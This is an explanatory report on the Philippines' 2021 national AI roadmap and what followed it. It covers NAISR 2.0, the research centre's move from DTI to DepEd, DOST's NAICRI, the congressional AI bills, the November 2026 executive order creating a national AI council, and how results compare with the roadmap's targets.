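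The roadmap does not discuss risks from highly capable systems. DTI defined artificial general intelligence as a machine's hypothetical ability to learn any intellectual task that a person can, noted that it did not exist, and limited the roadmap to narrow AI. That was a reasonable choice for an industrial plan in 2020. But although DTI expected AI development to accelerate, it set no point at which the government should reconsider the choice.

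DTI expanded this part of the plan in NAISR 2.0, its 2024 revision of the roadmap, and renamed the fourth dimension from "Regulation" to "AI Governance and Ethics". Responsible governance also became one of six objectives, according to OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies. The revised plan again proposes a committee of ethics experts, which suggests that the committee in task 42 still did not exist in 2024. The proposed committee would now also "ensure compliance", although the Philippines still had no AI law.

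### Rules first or industry first

Shortly before the May 2025 elections, Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, wrote in Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* that the government had paid far more attention to developing AI than to making its use responsible. At least six AI bills were before the House of Representatives, all stuck in committee. Meanwhile, agencies were acting separately. The election commission had banned the use of deepfakes for disinformation in campaigns, and DICT was preparing a similar directive. Enriquez feared this would lead to overlapping mandates.

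Much of the criticism was economic. Enriquez cited estimates that AI could eliminate up to 300,000 outsourcing jobs, about 15% of the sector, and warned that Filipinos might be left with only the mechanical work of training AI systems. Enriquez also said that unclear rules could drive investors to other countries, in agreement with DTI, which had listed legal uncertainty among the barriers to adoption in 2021. Enriquez added that regulation was "not a silver bullet" and that research funding, public awareness and local experts mattered just as much.

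Ferrer (2026) took the opposing view in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, arguing that Congress was trying to regulate an AI economy the Philippines does not have. Ferrer shared Enriquez's worry about the threat to outsourcing, which employed 1.57 million people in 2023, but concluded that the country should build an AI industry before restricting it.

Ferrer's argument is strongest against rules for companies that develop AI, since the country has few such companies and compliance would cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than a multinational. It is weaker against rules on how companies and agencies use AI. In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz (2026) point out that AI already affects Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring and public services. Imported software that wrongly rejects a loan application harms the applicant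 as much as local software would. The three writers nevertheless oppose copying other countries' rules into one "monolithic law". They consider it more urgent to improve coordination between agencies and have enough skilled staff to enforce whatever rules the country adopts.

### Bills, a framework and a council

Bayongan and colleagues counted at least 50 bills and resolutions on AI in the two chambers of the current Congress between its start in July 2025 and June 2026. One of them, House Bill 13, would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, penalise certain uses of AI and set up bodies to deal with job displacement, according to Policy Observatory's *HB 00013* (2025). Ferrer and Tupaz's *From principles to practice* (2026) explains that House Bills 2827 and 3195 each list five rights people should have in relation to AI.

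The House has also been working on an Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. More of the bill's provisions concern building AI than restricting it, according to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), a Philstar.com report. It would fund researchers' access to computing and encourage small businesses and schools to use AI. About 60 representatives of agencies, companies, universities and civil society attended deliberations on the bill in July 2026. No AI statute appears to have passed by early December.

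NEDA's *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2025) treated governance and ethics as issues that cut across all uses of AI. Later that year, the planning agency became the Department of Economy, Planning and Development (DEPDev), and it went on to draft an AI governance framework. DEPDev undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon described the framework as "human-centered and rights-based", according to the Inquirer's *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout*. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. then asked for changes to make it "more workable and flexible", the planning secretary told the Inquirer for *AI governance framework coming*.

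Marcos adopted the framework on 12 November 2026 through Executive Order 131. It covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a "risk-based policy toolkit" and the resources needed to carry it out, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy, infra* (2026). As written, the framework includes matching rules to risk, which DTI left out in 2021.

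Executive Order 131 also partly settles who is in charge. Marcos had earlier told DOST to lead research and policy recommendations on AI, according to PCO's *Malacañang pushes for responsible AI use, warns vs disinformation ahead of SONA*, a government press release. But as late as June 2026, Bayongan and colleagues wrote that no law or executive order named a lead institution. The order gives the coordinating role to a new National Artificial Intelligence Council, which reports to the president. The executive secretary, who heads the president's office, chairs it, and the planning secretary is vice-chair. The council will coordinate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026).

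The Philippines has a lead body for AI but no single lead department. An executive order can direct government agencies, but new criminal penalties for companies that misuse AI would need an act of Congress. Vietnam has had a comprehensive AI law in force since March 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the companies that build and use them.

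## How the roadmap was received and what was carried out

The first reactions were friendly, partly because DTI chose who gave them. DTI's published launch programme lists Aldaba on a panel with Gregory Domingo, a former trade secretary who was advising the conglomerate SM Investments; the head of the web company Proweaver; Rey Untal of the outsourcing association; and Tirso Ronquillo of the association of state universities.

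### Reactions in 2021

Untal had the most at stake, because DTI wanted outsourcing firms to move into data work. His support depended on N-CAIR, which did not exist yet. He hoped the centre would help create higher-value jobs, and Ibañez (2021) reported that he saw a "great opportunity" for the industry and the centre to design training together, using real problems from the industries that Philippine firms serve.

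Four days after the launch, Senator Win Gatchalian also welcomed N-CAIR. In a Senate of the Philippines press release, *Gatchalian lauds proposed AI research center* (2021), he added that senior high schools should teach the basic skills that the roadmap's workforce plans required.

The Manila Bulletin editorial *Leveling up to AI* (2021) called DTI's enthusiasm "laudable" but pointed out that India, a rival in outsourcing, was already the world's fourth-largest producer of AI research papers. Indian investors had put an estimated $1.2 billion into AI deals between 2015 and 2019, and American investors had put $858 million into Indian AI companies.

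The Indian investors' share alone comes to about 85 cents per person in India. DTI's figure for the Philippines was less than one cent per person, although it may cover a shorter period. India also has experience serving foreign clients, which was DTI's main argument for putting the hub in the Philippines. The Bulletin proposed that the government persuade investors of Filipinos' talent and their tradition of helping one another, but neither is much of an advantage over a competitor with more researchers and capital.

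DTI held a follow-up webinar on AI in industry in October 2021, with speakers from universities and companies. More than 450 people took part, according to DTI's *2021 1st CIG Talks Focused on the Prospects and Challenges* (2021). Otherwise there was little published discussion of the roadmap in 2021 and 2022. Civil society groups do not seem to have produced a detailed response, although DTI had written in the roadmap that the plan needed public consultations and that citizens should hold companies and the government to ethical standards.

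### From N-CAIR to CAIR

DTI took more than three years to open a research centre. In 2022 Trade Secretary Lopez still expected conglomerates to pay the $20 million cost, but he left office that June, when Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Duterte as president. Nothing suggests that the conglomerates ever paid. DTI received an extra 350.5 million pesos for the centre in its 2024 budget, according to ABS-CBN News' *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research*. That is about $6 million, less than a third of the earlier estimate.

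Alfredo Pascual, Marcos's trade secretary, launched the Center for AI Research (CAIR) together with NAISR 2.0 on 3 July 2024. He wanted the center to eventually earn revenue so that it would need less public money. Erika Legara, who had helped write the roadmap, became the center's head. DTI (2024) also named Sebastian Ibañez as her deputy and listed four data scientists on the staff.

CAIR was much smaller than the planned N-CAIR, which DTI had intended to run a national data centre, a research cloud and its own supercomputers. The 2024 announcement mentions none of these. CAIR was "exploring" Amazon Web Services software for public services, starting with healthcare, and was discussing joint research with AI Singapore, that country's national AI programme. DTI still described CAIR as a centre for the whole economy, with work on farming, cities and disasters.

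### The move to the Department of Education

CAIR stayed at DTI for less than eight months. Pascual stepped down four weeks after the launch, and on 20 February 2025 the Department of Education (DepEd) reopened the centre as the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR). DepEd (2025) said E-CAIR would build on the work CAIR had started.

The two departments explained the move differently. Education Secretary Sonny Angara told reporters that the centre seemed to be "no longer a priority under the current administration" and that he had offered to use it for education (Chi, 2025, *'This is the future': DepEd sets up AI hub*). Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025) reports that Cristina Roque, Pascual's successor, said research "does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise. Roque's reason is less convincing, because DepEd runs schools. DOST was the obvious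 choice if DTI wanted a research department to take over.

DepEd took on the centre's leaders and unfinished projects. Legara became managing director of E-CAIR, and Ibañez remained deputy chief. Before the move, the team had begun designing software to detect stunting, wasting and disabilities in children. DTI also handed over ten powerful computers on 15 April, according to the Daily Guardian's *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education*. It is unclear what happened to the rest of the 350.5 million pesos. Domingo reported in *DepEd allocates P100M to operate MIT-reviewed AI center* that DepEd has since allocated 100 million pesos of its own to run the centre.

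The move changed whom the centre serves. DepEd set it up in partnership with the Southeast Asian Ministers of Education Organization, and a notice from DepEd Dasmariñas, a local schools office, explains that it works primarily for DepEd. Its seven projects are all about schools:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| SALIKSEEK | Answer common questions from the public with generative AI |
| TALINO | Match donors with schools that need help |
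| PAARAL | Find gaps in education subsidies |
| SABAY | Screen pupils for disabilities |
| SIGLA | Detect stunted and underweight pupils |
| LIGTAS | Map the natural hazards that schools face |
| DUNONG | Analyse results of the exam for school principals |

The list comes from the slides *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science*, by the centre's deputy chief, Ibañez (2025). In the same slides, E-CAIR's mission is to make the Philippines a "center of excellence" in AI research in Southeast Asia, and its vision includes attracting multinational companies. These were DTI's ambitions in 2021, but none of the seven projects serves them directly. The projects also don't include help for small manufacturers with their machine data, which DTI had promised.

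DepEd and DTI expected to release all seven tools in June 2025. The following month, Manila Bulletin's *AI training* (2025), another editorial, described E-CAIR as "already delivering" software for distributing school vouchers, screening pupils and mapping hazards. The editorial did not report how many schools were using the tools or how often they made mistakes. Accuracy matters most for the screening tools, since a child wrongly screened as healthy may not get help.

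Aldaba was still a DTI undersecretary at the July 2024 launch, but by June 2025 she had left and was also at DepEd, as an adviser. Development Asia, a knowledge site of the Asian Development Bank, describes her as one of DTI's longest-serving undersecretaries. It lists her as strategic adviser to E-CAIR and to the secretariat of the council that oversees the national framework of educational qualifications. She is also an emeritus fellow at PIDS, where she worked before joining DTI.

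### What NAISR 2.0 kept and changed

In NAISR 2.0, DTI kept the 2021 roadmap's two pillars, four dimensions and seven imperatives, along with most of its diagnosis of why firms hold back from adopting AI.

DTI cut the number of tasks from 42 to 30. According to the OECD, the new plan clearly assigns lead responsibilities, which the 2021 tables did not do. That would be an improvement, but the Philippine government's own contact point submitted the OECD entry that describes it. Ibañez's slides still list at least four agencies for most of the imperatives. These include the finance and budget departments, without whose support the other agencies could pay for little.

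The main addition was generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code. DTI had finished the first roadmap about two years before ChatGPT made this technology widely known. DTI presented generative AI mainly as an opportunity, as did Arsenio Balisacan, then head of the planning agency NEDA. In his speech at the launch, *Message of Support*, Balisacan (2024) cited McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide, with much of the value in marketing, customer service and product development. Many Philippine outsourcing firms sell customer service, so some of that value could come from clients needing fewer Filipino agents. Balisacan said that the government should retrain displaced workers, but did not estimate how many there would be.

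DTI launched the revision before it was complete. Aldaba told the Philippine News Agency that DTI would set targets for investment, jobs and AI's contribution to GDP by the end of 2024. "We are still discussing about it because our AI direction is still broad," she said. The OECD entry, dated April 2026, contains no such targets. DTI did repeat its aim of raising research spending to 1% of GDP, a UNESCO benchmark it had also cited in 2021.

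### DOST takes over

On 30 April 2025, ten months after DTI launched NAISR 2.0, Science Secretary Renato Solidum presented DOST's proposal for a separate National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH). According to Manila Bulletin's *Gov't eyes 2028 roadmap for ethical, inclusive AI development* (2025), the strategy runs to 2028 and has five areas: infrastructure, workforce, innovation, ethics and policy, and deployment. The first four resemble DTI's dimensions, and the strategy adds deployment, which means getting AI into everyday use.

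DOST had an advantage over DTI in money and research institutes. It planned to spend more than 2.6 billion pesos on AI projects by 2028, over seven times the extra funding DTI got for CAIR, and to increase the country's high-performance computing power 26-fold. It already had a part in most of the tasks in the 2021 roadmap.

On 26 February 2026 DOST launched the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI). Its purpose is similar to N-CAIR's, as it brings computing, research programmes and shared software platforms together in one institution. But it belongs to the government, whereas Lopez and Monterola had wanted private companies to run N-CAIR. DOST's technology institute, DOST-ASTI, justified the new centre in *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026) by pointing to fragmented infrastructure, limited data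 and a weak path from research to practical use, problems much like those DTI had complained of in 2021.

NAICRI grew out of a DOST research programme, and most of the results so far are the programme's prototypes. DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes* describes several of them. vBANT.AI learns from Metro Manila traffic footage to recognise jeepneys, tricycles and motorcycles, and is meant to send live counts to traffic signals. The sensors now in use often miss the smaller vehicles. The system was due to enter pilot testing in the programme's second year. Other teams are developing software to identify fabrics and a tool to help forest officers recognise illegally logged wood from its microscopic structure. The institute also ran more than ten training events, which reached over 400 researchers, officials and people from small businesses.

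DOST created NAICRI through its own programme and did not mention the 2021 roadmap in its account of the centre's first year, so it would be wrong to count NAICRI as a delayed result of the roadmap. The roadmap may have made the idea of a national centre familiar, but there is no direct evidence of this.

In September 2026, DICT also launched an eight-year AI infrastructure roadmap that calls for an estimated $34.4 billion of public and private investment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026). By then, three departments had each published a national plan for all or part of AI. Two months later, President Marcos created the National Artificial Intelligence Council to coordinate such work.

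### Results against the 2021 targets

The clearest test is the Global Innovation Index, where DTI had aimed for the top 30 and the top three in Southeast Asia. In September 2026 the Philippines ranked 52nd of 139 economies, and its ranking for innovation inputs had slipped (Newsbytes.PH, *PH ranks 52nd in 2026 Global Innovation Index as innovation inputs slip*, 2026). Singapore ranked fifth (Xinhua, *Singapore ranks 5th in Global Innovation Index 2026*, 2026), and Thailand ranked 44th, one place behind Vietnam (Bangkokbiznews, a Thai business news site, 2026). The Philippines was therefore at best fourth in the region.

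| Measure | Around the launch | Target or proposal | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Innovation Index | 50th of 131 (2020) | Top 30, and top 3 in Southeast Asia, within five years | 52nd of 139 (2026) | Missed |
| Internet speed | 17.83 Mbps mobile, 27.07 Mbps fixed (October 2020) | 1 Mbps in every household, world average in critical zones | No published figure for households or critical zones | Unknown |
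| Research spending | Under 0.2% of GDP in the roadmap, 0.32% in DOST's 2018 survey | About 0.4% of GDP | 0.30% of GDP (DTI, 2024) | Below the proposed level in 2024 |
| Major companies attracted | – | At least five by 2023 | No published count | Unknown |

The Philippines' fall of two places in the innovation index means little, because the index also grew by eight economies and the country ranked a little more than a third of the way down in both years. The missed target is also weak evidence that the roadmap failed, because the index measures many things besides AI.

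Research spending relative to GDP had stayed about the same or fallen slightly since 2018, judging by DOST's result for that year and DTI's 2024 figure. DTI's figure is about 50% higher than the roadmap's because the roadmap used an out-of-date figure.

The internet targets are hard to check. National speed tests are not enough, because DTI set the targets for individual households and for places such as economic zones and universities. Any gains in speed would also have several causes besides the roadmap, including the two DICT programmes that began before it. UNDP reported in March 2026 that 67% of people in the Philippines used the internet, a lower share than in Thailand or Vietnam. Broadband cost 11% of average income, nearly double the average for Southeast Asia. The government had clearly not achieved the roadmap's first task, which was to make the internet affordable for everyone.

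DTI does not appear to have published a list of companies that came because of the roadmap. Foreign investment in AI was still a concern five years after the roadmap. In *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race*, Zapanta (2026) described DICT's plan as an attempt to catch up with Asian countries that were better at attracting AI infrastructure.

### The readiness ranking

The Philippines has done better in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, which DTI did not use as a target. It rose from 65th in 2023 to 56th in 2024 and 49th in 2025, but this only returned it to about its rank in 2019, before the roadmap existed. Having an AI strategy also raises a government's score, so publishing one can improve a country's rank before any agency carries it out.

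### Later assessments

Few people have assessed the 2021 roadmap, and nobody seems to have checked its 42 tasks one by one. Aldaba came closest to judging it in July 2024, when she acknowledged that it had mentioned ethics and regulation without setting out detailed principles. She was presenting its replacement at the time, and did not say how many of the tasks the agencies had completed.

The assessments from 2025 and 2026 cover NAISR 2.0 or government policy as a whole. In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz credited DTI with NAISR 2.0 and the original CAIR, but said DOST led the national strategy. They described the government's efforts as "scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates". UNDP was more positive and saw a "strong policy drive" led by DOST, with DTI among the other departments involved. Its article names neither of DTI's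 roadmaps.

Franz de Leon, the director of DOST's technology institute, gave the most direct explanation for the slow progress. He said many earlier AI projects were technically sound but depended on temporary funding or particular teams. "The challenge was never ambition," he said. "It was continuity." De Leon was making the case for his own institute's new centre, but CAIR's history supports his explanation. CAIR lost its minister within a month and its department within eight months, and it survived because another secretary was willing to take it.

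Aldaba's former institute, PIDS, said that investment in AI would raise productivity only if the country also spent on skills, data systems and governance (Silvestre, *PIDS*, September 2026). DTI's 2021 roadmap included all three but had no budget for any of them.
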